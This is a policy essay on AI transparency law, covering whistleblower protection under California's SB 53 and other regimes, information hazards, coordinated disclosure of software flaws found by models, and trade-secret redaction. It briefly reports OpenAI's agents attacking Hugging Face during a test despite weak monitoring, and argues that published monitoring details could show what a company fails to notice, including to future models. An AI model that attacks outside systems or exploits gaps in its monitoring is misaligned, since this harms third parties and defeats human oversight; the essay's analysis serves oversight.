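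The US Supreme Court limited mandatory donor disclosure in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give the state a confidential list of their largest donors so that it could investigate fraud. The justices struck down the requirement by six votes to three because it applied to every charity, although the state rarely used the lists. California had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential documents online.

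The two decisions leave room for laws like Arizona's, which cover money spent on campaigns and exempt small donors. A law requiring every nonprofit that discusses AI to name all its supporters would probably fail. Rules requiring disclosure of positions and draft amendments are more likely to survive, since in 1954 the court upheld disclosure by people who lobby Congress directly. Litigation over donor disclosure continues. *Complaint against Anthony Albence and Kathy Jennings* (2026), a suit against two Delaware officials over compelled disclosure, relies on the 2021 ruling and on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958).

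In the Alabama case, the court stopped the state from obtaining the membership lists of a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became known. Billionaire investors have much less to fear from disclosure, but an AI company's staff may have good reason to worry. The FEC publishes the name and employer of anyone who gives a committee more than $200 in a year. An OpenAI engineer who gave $250 to a Public First super PAC would therefore appear in the same database as Brockman, the company's president, who gave to the opposing side. Raising the threshold to $10,000 would keep the engineer's name out of the database and still reveal every large donor discussed in this section.

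Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer used data from state elections between 2000 and 2008 to estimate that fewer than one donor per candidate stopped giving when states made contributions easier for the public to see. This is reassuring about ordinary campaigns, but few of those donors were giving to a cause their own employer might oppose.

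## Legal protection for whistleblowers

AI disclosure laws depend on employees reporting violations to the state, because usually only people inside the company can tell that a disclosure is false or incomplete. If a developer's framework promises a test and its system card describes the results, a regulator comparing the two documents will find nothing wrong, even if nobody ran the test. But an engineer who worries about an employer seeing a $250 political donation has far more to fear from reporting that employer to the state.

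Employees may also see a danger before it causes an incident. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. By the time the newspaper published its report, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Whistleblower laws are meant to get such warnings to officials earlier by forbidding employers to punish the people who give them.

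### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law, such as fraud or unpaid wages. But before SB 53, no California law required a developer to manage catastrophic risk, so an engineer who thought a model was too dangerous to release often had no violation to report.

OpenAI's exit agreements gave its staff another reason to keep quiet. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that people who left the company lost all their equity unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*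 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists revealed the terms in May 2024.

In June, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that their confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help either, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements over such risks and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

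Legislators can protect whistleblowers who report dangerous but legal conduct, either by covering reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking or by outlawing more kinds of dangerous conduct. SB 53 does some of both.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53's disclosure duties made more conduct illegal. An employee who knows that a company broke its own framework, hid a critical safety incident or published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can now report a violation of state law. The state's general whistleblower law protects every employee who does so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI considers the wider range of reportable problems SB 53's major success. The benefit is smaller if a developer writes a vague framework, because its staff then have fewer broken commitments to report.

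SB 53 also protects reports of danger that involve no violation, but only when they come from a "covered employee", whom the text in AGORA defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, but is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

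The high threshold for catastrophic risk still leaves employees unsure whether the law would protect them if they reported a danger. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an evaluator who found that a model could help criminals shut down hospitals would struggle to qualify, even if many patients were in danger. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". This overstates the problem, because the law requires reasonable cause and not proof, but an employee who depends on their salary may not want to risk having to show reasonable cause in court.

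A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who files a report, and share each quarter's reports with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The channel could get a warning past a manager who wants to ignore it. However, SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from working out who filed a report, which may be easy if only a few people knew the facts. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but has no claim under SB 53 for retaliation without reasonable cause for the belief.

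### Proving retaliation

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her former coworkers will have noticed this.

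SB 53 makes that proof easier. An employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. A judge who found the company's explanation 60% likely to be true would still have to rule against the company. These rules might not have helped the OpenAI executive, though, because concerns about children using a product are far from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. To be protected, she would probably have needed to report something she reasonably believed was illegal.

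A judge can also grant a temporary order before the case is decided if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider how the retaliation might frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. A successful employee can recover legal fees, and LawAI expects damages to be available as well. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

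SB 53 only partly deals with agreements like OpenAI's. It prohibits developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General. But San Francisco Public Press notes that the law does not mention companies taking back equity, and it does not bar agreements that forbid public criticism. Its definition of a covered employee also includes only employees, so a person who has already left may not qualify.

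### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of the bill protected employees, contractors, board members and company officers. San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines between September 2 and 5, 2025, so that only staff in safety roles were protected when reporting catastrophic danger. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not say who had asked for them.

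Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the result. He said that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies, and that Encode took the developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Secrecy is a good reason to limit who receives a report but a weaker reason to limit who can make one, because a contractor who tells the Attorney General about a skipped test reveals no more than an employee would. Gandhi's argument about the number of people protected is stronger, since a small state office could waste time on poorly informed complaints. But the law already requires reasonable cause, which would exclude many of them.

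SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before it has hurt anyone. A comparison table in San Francisco Public Press incorrectly states that it does not. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the law uses that term to define which employees are covered and what companies must report, not to limit what employees can report.

### An evaluator, a contractor and an engineer

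Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have people review what a new model does on the company's servers, then quietly stops the reviews. One of the developer's tests also suggests that the model could help someone release a deadly pathogen, and the framework does not require the company to act on the result. Stopping the reviews violates SB 53, but releasing the model may be legal.

| Who goes to the Attorney General | Protection for reporting the stopped reviews | Protection for reporting the pathogen result |
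|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the staff | Yes | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic |
| Contractor | Probably none | Probably none |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Yes, under California's general law | Uncertain |

The evaluator has the strongest claim to legal protection because assessing these risks is her job. She could no longer be certain of that protection if she took the result to a newspaper.

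A contractor may know as much as an employee, because developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for weaknesses. LawAI finds no protection for companies that provide evaluations, even when they help a government investigation. A contractor who works full time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that he is really an employee, but he would have to decide whether to speak up before knowing if the court would agree.

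An engineer's protection depends on how a court reads "covered employee". Someone who guards the model's weights could plausibly qualify, because theft of the weights can lead to a critical safety incident. Someone who makes training run faster has a much weaker claim, and might be better protected by reporting a violation. For example, if the company has publicly said that the model could not help with a pathogen, any employee with reasonable cause to believe the statement is misleading can report it.

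CalMatters reports that the expert panel behind Newsom's November 2026 plan recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees. This would help the contractor in the example and people in Kokotajlo's position, but not the engineer, unless legislators also widened the definition of a covered employee.

### Other American laws

New York kept whistleblower provisions out of the RAISE Act and relies on its general labour law. That law covers employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough, so the danger doesn't have to be catastrophic. Employees usually have to try to alert their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. All three people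 in the example would probably be better protected in New York than in California.

Illinois amended its general Whistleblower Act from January 2025 to cover employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Neither state's law helps most people at OpenAI or Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco.

A federal law could remove these differences. Three Republican and three Democratic US senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report to Congress, the Justice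 Department or their own managers. Workers whose employers retaliated could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

The bill was still pending in Congress on November 5, 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

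Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the text could also leave out evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second omission would matter because SB 53 and its successors contain most of the American rules that a developer could break. An employee who reported a false system card might have to show that the company had also ignored a specific danger.

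### The European directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than SB 53. It protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. An employer that punishes someone who made a protected report must prove that it had another, justified reason.

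The directive protects reports of lawbreaking, so in theory it has the gap that the Right to Warn letter described. The gap is smaller in practice because the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. A provider that ignored the pathogen result in the example would probably be breaking the Act.

The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, months before the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection applied to AI Act reports. People can use it anonymously and exchange encrypted messages with officials. The Office can therefore learn about a misleading Model Report that no outsider has seen. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer employed in San Francisco who reports to Brussels could still have to rely on American law if fired.

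### Reports to officials and reports to the press

Companies fear that whistleblower protection could let an employee give away valuable or dangerous information and then claim immunity. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving the strongest protection to confidential reports to officials. An evaluator can, for example, show that the company skipped a test without handing over a model's weights.

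American trade secret law already works partly this way. Since 2016, it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Because of this condition, the evaluator in the example could be confident of immunity if she revealed secret details about the stopped reviews, but less confident if she described the pathogen result.

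Officials can also leak what whistleblowers report to them. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, but the reports go to the Attorney General, whose office once accidentally put confidential lists of charity donors online.

A larger weakness is that officials may be unable to act even when an evaluator reports a real danger through the proper channel. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

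The EU directive sensibly also protects whistleblowers who go public after officials fail to take appropriate action, normally within three months, or when they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger. This lets companies keep their secrets in most cases and gives officials a reason to act on warnings. The exception for imminent danger matters because three months may be too long to wait if a model will go on sale next week.

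Public warnings have had more visible effects than confidential ones so far. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives." The post spread widely. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised outside evaluators access to the company's systems, and OpenAI matched the promise on access. Coxon's post may not have caused these responses, since AI companies were also disclosing a series of incidents. SB 53 would have given him little protection if he had posted the warning while still employed, because he worked on training models, outside the obvious safety roles, and because he addressed the public.

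### Paying for information

Protection from retaliation can at best return whistleblowers to where they started, and many end up worse off. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Some American laws therefore offer rewards.

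The False Claims Act lets people sue companies that cheat the federal government and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. In the 2024 financial year, such suits brought in more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion recovered under the act. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. It had paid out more than $2 billion by late 2024.

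Dyck and his co-authors offer evidence that rewards uncover frauds that would otherwise stay hidden, which large payments alone don't show. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and rewards are often available, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

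Rewards may also deter misconduct. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the commission's programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at newly exposed companies, compared with companies that already faced similar rewards under state laws. Any such estimate is uncertain because researchers can count only detected frauds. Still, the two studies' findings are consistent.

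Some AI employees may already qualify for a reward if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission that their company has misled investors about safety. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive their right to such rewards. The commission's rules forbid companies to obstruct people from reporting to it. Anthropic's planned IPO would make reporting to the commission more useful to its staff, because a listed company has to tell investors much more about its risks.

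A reward based on SB 53's penalties would be too small. Even 30% of the maximum $1 million fine is $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. Under the commission's rule, a single $1 million fine would not qualify for a reward, since the sanctions must exceed that amount. There would also be no fine to share if the reported danger broke no law. California could instead compensate whistleblowers for lost equity, or pay a fixed sum when a report leads a developer to correct a serious problem. Paying a fixed sum would require officials who can tell a serious problem from an ordinary disagreement among engineers.

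## When published information helps attackers

More disclosure can sometimes make people less safe, because some of what regulators and researchers want to know about AI models could also help a criminal get past a safeguard or attack a hospital's computers. A developer that publishes facts about a danger informs anyone who might exploit them, whereas an employee who reports the same facts to the Attorney General informs only a few officials.

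### Kinds of dangerous information

The term information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applies it in *Information Hazards* (2011) to true information that could cause harm directly or help someone cause it.

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The answers to a detailed test of biological skills could also be a data hazard. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. For example, if a developer announces that its model can break into most computers, intelligence agencies learn that such a model is worth building, even though the announcement reveals no method. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many known facts are most useful to attackers. Attackers have many methods to choose from, and a report that singled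 out the most promising ones would shorten their search.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include the risk that a competitor learns a firm's secrets, and even the risk of embarrassment. He doesn't try to weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so a developer that calls something an information hazard still has to explain why it should stay secret.

Most of what developers disclose carries little danger of this kind.

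| Information | Help to an attacker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance rules, such as who can stop a release | Almost none | They reveal no technical weakness |
| Lobbying and political spending | Almost none | They reveal no technical weakness |
| Methods of shaping a model's behaviour in training | Little | They rarely reveal a specific weakness |
| Test scores | Some | They show what is possible and which models are most capable |
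| Details of monitoring | Much | They can show what the company fails to notice |
| Security arrangements for model weights | Much | They can show a thief where the defences are weak |
| Detailed biological test questions and answers | Much | They can contain practical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere |
| Unpatched software flaws | Much, until users install a fix | Attackers can use them directly |

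Charnock and colleagues distinguish training methods, which they think developers can generally describe safely, from the specific safeguards that catch violations. Future models may also read what developers publish about how people monitor models.

Kolt and colleagues decide who should receive information mainly by its subject, which has some odd results. Under their proposal, a list of known weaknesses in a developer's software would go only to governments. The results of penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in, would also go to outside experts and rival developers, although they may describe the same weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues take more account of how dangerous the information is when they suggest that a developer could report dangerous capabilities to only some of the participating government agencies.

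### Weighing scrutiny against harm

A simple rule can help decide who should see a piece of information. The audience should grow as long as the added scrutiny is worth more than the added expected harm, which is

(rise in the chance that an attacker learns it) × (added chance of harm if the attacker does) × (size of the harm).

Suppose a document describes a weakness in a developer's monitoring. Attackers have a 5% chance of learning about the weakness even if the developer tells nobody. Publication raises that chance to 60%, while a confidential report to a regulator raises it only to 8%, because the regulator might leak the report. Knowing about the weakness makes an attacker 2 percentage points more likely to cause $1 billion in harm. The expected costs are

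Publication: (60% − 5%) × 2% × $1 billion = $11 million

Regulator only: (8% − 5%) × 2% × $1 billion = $0.6 million.

The regulator should see the document if the regulator's scrutiny is worth more than $600,000. Publication is justified only if public scrutiny would add at least $10.4 million to the value of the regulator's scrutiny.

Now suppose the document shows that nobody on the safety team has the authority to stop a release. An attacker can do very little with that, so the added chance of harm might be 0.01%. The expected cost of publication is then $55,000, which is small compared with the benefit of letting journalists, customers and the company's own staff object.

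These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, especially the added chance of harm. If that chance were 0.2% instead of 2% in the first example, publication would cost $1.1 million. But the rule prevents the common mistake of blaming publication for everything an attacker might do with the information. If attackers already had a 55% chance of learning about the weakness, publication would add only 5 percentage points and cost $1 million.

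The rule doesn't account for the fact that a company can't take back what it has published, though it can still publish later what it withholds now. This is a good reason to start with a small audience when the danger is unclear, as long as someone sets a date to reconsider. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting auditors and regulators see information on how an internal model relates to public ones before the public does.

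### Ambushes and firewalls

Soldiers and computer scientists have long given opposite advice about secrecy. American posters in the Second World War warned that "loose lips sink ships", while security experts like to say there is "no security through obscurity". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain when each side is right by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

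| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders who need it |

An army planning an ambush belongs in the military category. The enemy can't test the ambush repeatedly to learn how it works, and commanders can move their own troops without telling anyone else. The maker of a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted network traffic, faces attackers who can easily try thousands of times and learn from each failure. The maker can't give orders to its many customers, and it can't easily warn them all without alerting attackers too. Secrecy therefore protects the army much better than the firewall.

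Secrecy can also harm defenders by keeping helpful experts away. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that open analysis has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that a system's designers had missed. They quote Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher system should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, and its owner can replace it.

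AI developers have safeguards of both types. Anyone with an account can test what a public chatbot refuses to do, so a company gains little by hiding its general rules. Anthropic's system card for two models released in September 2026 describes which kinds of cybersecurity requests the public model blocks. Honest programmers need this information, and attackers could have found it by asking the model. The defenses around the servers that hold a model's weights are more like the ambush, because testing them may alert the company.

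Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to follow for AI than for ciphers because a developer's monitoring usually has no equivalent of a key, a small secret that the company can keep while publishing everything else. The developer can still let experts test its monitoring in private. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safeguards. The testers found several weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. In Swire's terms this was information sharing, since the people who could fix the weaknesses learned about them before attackers did.

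### Flaws that are hard to patch

A software company that learns of a flaw can usually write a patch and send it to its users. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether AI has the same advantage. The factors they consider include whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway and whether an adequate defence is possible. Voice fraud illustrates their concern, because a bank can patch its website in a day but can't stop all its customers from believing a convincing fake voice.

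The earlier example shows how much the ability to patch matters. Suppose that a confidential report leads to no repair, so the total expected harm from the weakness is 8% × 2% × $1 billion = $1.6 million. If the developer publishes and nobody repairs the weakness, the expected harm is $12 million. Publication is safer only if it leads to a repair before an attack at least

1 − 1.6/12 ≈ 87%

of the time. That might be realistic for a small bug in a well-run program but not for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

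Now suppose attackers can probe the system easily. They have a 40% chance of finding the weakness on their own and a 43% chance after a confidential report, so the expected harm without publication is $8.6 million. Publication is then safer even if it leads to a timely repair only 28% of the time. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning is therefore strongest when attackers are unlikely to find a flaw and defenders are unlikely to fix it.

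Some dangerous biological knowledge meets both conditions, but a chatbot's safeguards often meet neither, because attackers can probe them and the developer can update the model on its own servers overnight. AI can therefore be easier to patch than ordinary software, whose users have to install the update. This advantage disappears once a developer releases the weights, because people can keep using the old copy.

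OpenAI's GPT-2 was the best-known early test of withholding an AI model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this language model but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had released their own copy, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing power to train.

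The copy suggests that OpenAI's secrecy did little to stop a determined group with a modest budget. The announcement had also shown everyone what was possible. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight but that the concern was highly reasonable at the time. That seems fair, since the delay had few downsides and gave researchers a few months to look for misuse. However, GPT-2's case is weak evidence about more capable models, because a harmless model would have done no damage under any release policy.

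### Bird flu and biological tests

Biologists had a much more serious dispute in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In December, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

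Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories tracking bird flu could look for the same mutations in the wild. Officials considered sharing the details only with people who had a legitimate need for them, but participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. In March the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, and both had appeared by the end of June.

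Nobody has publicly linked an outbreak to either paper, but that is little reassurance because the risk was always supposed to be rare. The dispute itself also did harm, since months of headlines about censorship made far more people aware of these experiments than two technical papers normally would have. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because an adversary may conclude that a hidden idea is valuable.

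Researchers were better prepared when a similar problem arose in 2025. A team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of toxins could get past the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Before publishing, the team spent months working privately with the companies on a patch. It then published the main finding but gave control of the sensitive data and code to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks who is asking for them. This restriction remained useful after publication because the patched software still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work.

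The team avoided the choice journals faced in 2012 between telling everyone and telling nobody. It also showed that defenders can sometimes patch a biosecurity weakness if it is in software.

Developers of biological tests for AI models usually publish the scores but keep the questions private. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners introduced in 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Anyone can see from these scores that a public model knows a worrying amount about laboratory work. Publishing the questions and answers would add little to that warning but could help someone stuck on an experiment, so the test's creators restricted access to them. In its 2025 system cards, OpenAI likewise reported scores on troubleshooting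 tests without publishing the questions.

Keeping the questions secret also keeps such tests useful, because a model trained on published questions could score well without having the skill being tested. But readers then have to trust that the questions are hard and that the company ran the test properly. A developer could reduce this problem without much danger by publishing the number of questions, who wrote them, how experts scored and how many attempts the model had.

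### Software flaws that models find

Security researchers already have a standard compromise between secrecy and publication, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The delay protects users, and the deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the report.

AI models have strained this system. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It had also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model. The company limited access to about 50 organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so they could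 repair their products first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this as largely the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long wanted.

At the launch, Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had patched them yet. Withholding the details was clearly right, since an attacker can use a published flaw immediately, while the public gains almost nothing from knowing exactly where it is.

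Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to a copy of its public dashboard from that day. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12%. The share with a known patch had doubled, but the number without one had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and others had only just received a report. Even so, many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't work faster when a model finds more flaws.

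Anthropic's policy is to publish details of a software flaw once its disclosure period ends. If the maintainers haven't fixed the flaw by then, publication helps attackers, but silence leaves users unaware that they should stop using the program. Giving volunteer maintainers a longer deadline than large companies would make sense, since the deadline exists mainly to pressure people who could fix the flaw but choose not to.

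Software can remain at risk after its maintainers publish a patch, because attackers may learn about the flaw from the fix and many users install updates late. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could write working attacks for known flaws that many users had not yet patched. Coordinated disclosure relies on most users updating before attackers are ready, and capable models give users less time to do so. This weakens the contrast that Shevlane and Dafoe drew in 2019 between software and AI, because defenders can no longer count on patching software in time.

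### Secrecy that hides weak safeguards

Keeping safeguards secret from attackers also makes it harder for outsiders to find their faults. A detailed public account of OpenAI's monitoring could have helped an attacker, but it could also have helped an outside expert notice the gaps, which the company later admitted, before the July attack on Hugging Face.

That scrutiny can be valuable enough to justify publishing hazardous details, though it isn't in the following example. Suppose a developer's monitoring has a 3% chance of failing and causing $1 billion in harm, an expected loss of $30 million. If a competent regulator reads about the monitoring and lowers the chance to 2%, its scrutiny is worth $10 million. If publication then lowers the chance to 1.5%, the additional scrutiny is worth another $5 million, less than the $10.4 million that publication added to the expected cost in the earlier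 example. The developer should therefore tell only the regulator.

But if nobody at the regulator understands the report, the regulator's scrutiny is worth nothing. Public scrutiny that halved the original risk would then be worth $15 million, and publishing would be the better choice.

Companies can also use security as a pretext for withholding information. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up to his earlier model, distinguishes secrecy meant to stop attackers from secrecy meant to beat competitors. An AI developer can have both motives for withholding a document, and outsiders can't easily tell which one was decisive. Even an honest developer is likely to withhold too much, because it bears all the embarrassment of revealing a weak safeguard but only part of the harm if the safeguard fails.

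Security concerns can't explain everything AI developers leave undisclosed. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas", and the gaps they list include how developers acquire data and what effects their models have after release. Information about either wouldn't usually help an attacker get past a safeguard.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, raises a similar objection to the Mythos announcement. It points out that Anthropic's launch materials advertised thousands of serious flaws, but the 244-page system card gives no count of them and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. Anthropic's launch post did give some figures for flaw reports that people had reviewed, but the complaint about the system card is fair. A total or a false-positive rate wouldn't show an attacker where to look, and it would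 have helped readers judge whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed.

The later dashboard shows that Anthropic could publish such totals safely. It also shows that maintainers outside the company had patched 629 of the flaws by November. Those patches are better evidence that the flaws were real than Anthropic's own count is, because each one required someone else to accept that the flaw was worth fixing.

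A company can make its secrecy easier to check. When it withholds a report on a flaw, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered them. Once the company publishes the report, readers can use the code to confirm that the company wrote it by the date it claimed. Developers that redact public documents for security reasons, as the state laws allow, could also say what kind of attack they fear and when they expect the danger to pass.

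A good way to test a company's motives for withholding details is to ask it to show them to a qualified expert who is bound to secrecy and doesn't work for a rival. This adds little risk of an attack, so a company that still refuses is probably more worried about what the expert would conclude than about attacks.

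## Trade secrets, competition and compelled speech

AI developers call information "sensitive" both when it would help criminals and when it would help competitors, but the public bears most of the harm only in the first case. If an attacker uses a published weakness to shut down a hospital, only the attacker gains. If a rival copies a better way of cleaning training data, the inventor loses sales, but customers get another good model. If the rival copies a better safety test, the public is probably safer. The public still has an interest in protecting trade secrets, because a company might not pay for research that its rivals can copy for free.

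### What rivals would learn

Elon Musk's company xAI gave an unusually detailed account of how disclosure could help its rivals when it asked a federal court to block a California law on training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that rivals who knew its data sources would immediately acquire any they lacked. It also argues that knowing the size of its datasets would help rivals find gaps in their own training, and that its cleaning methods would show which data xAI values most.

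| Information | What a rival gains | What it can often find out already |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources to acquire, and a mix that works | Some sources, from licensing deals and copyright lawsuits |
| Training methods | A way to skip failed experiments | A good deal, from research papers, staff who change jobs and the model's output |
| Division of computing power | Which research the company finds most promising | Rough totals, but little about the division |
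| Release plans | Time to bring forward its own launch | Hints from customers, testers and leaks |

Rivals can infer a lot from a finished model. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid the model's raw reasoning, partly to keep a competitive advantage. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in mathematics and coding, and published its method. Companies also train models on the output of rivals' models. According to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 30, 2026* (2026), Elon Musk testified that "generally all the AI companies" do this and that xAI had "partly" done it with OpenAI's models.

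A foreign company can do the same from a country where American courts have little power over it. It would probably learn less from a typical safety framework than from using the model. Release plans and how a company divides its computing power are harder to infer, but this information loses its value quickly. A launch date is useless to rivals after the launch, so delaying its publication by several months would remove most of the harm.

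### Redaction under SB 53

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, has no trade-secret exemption.

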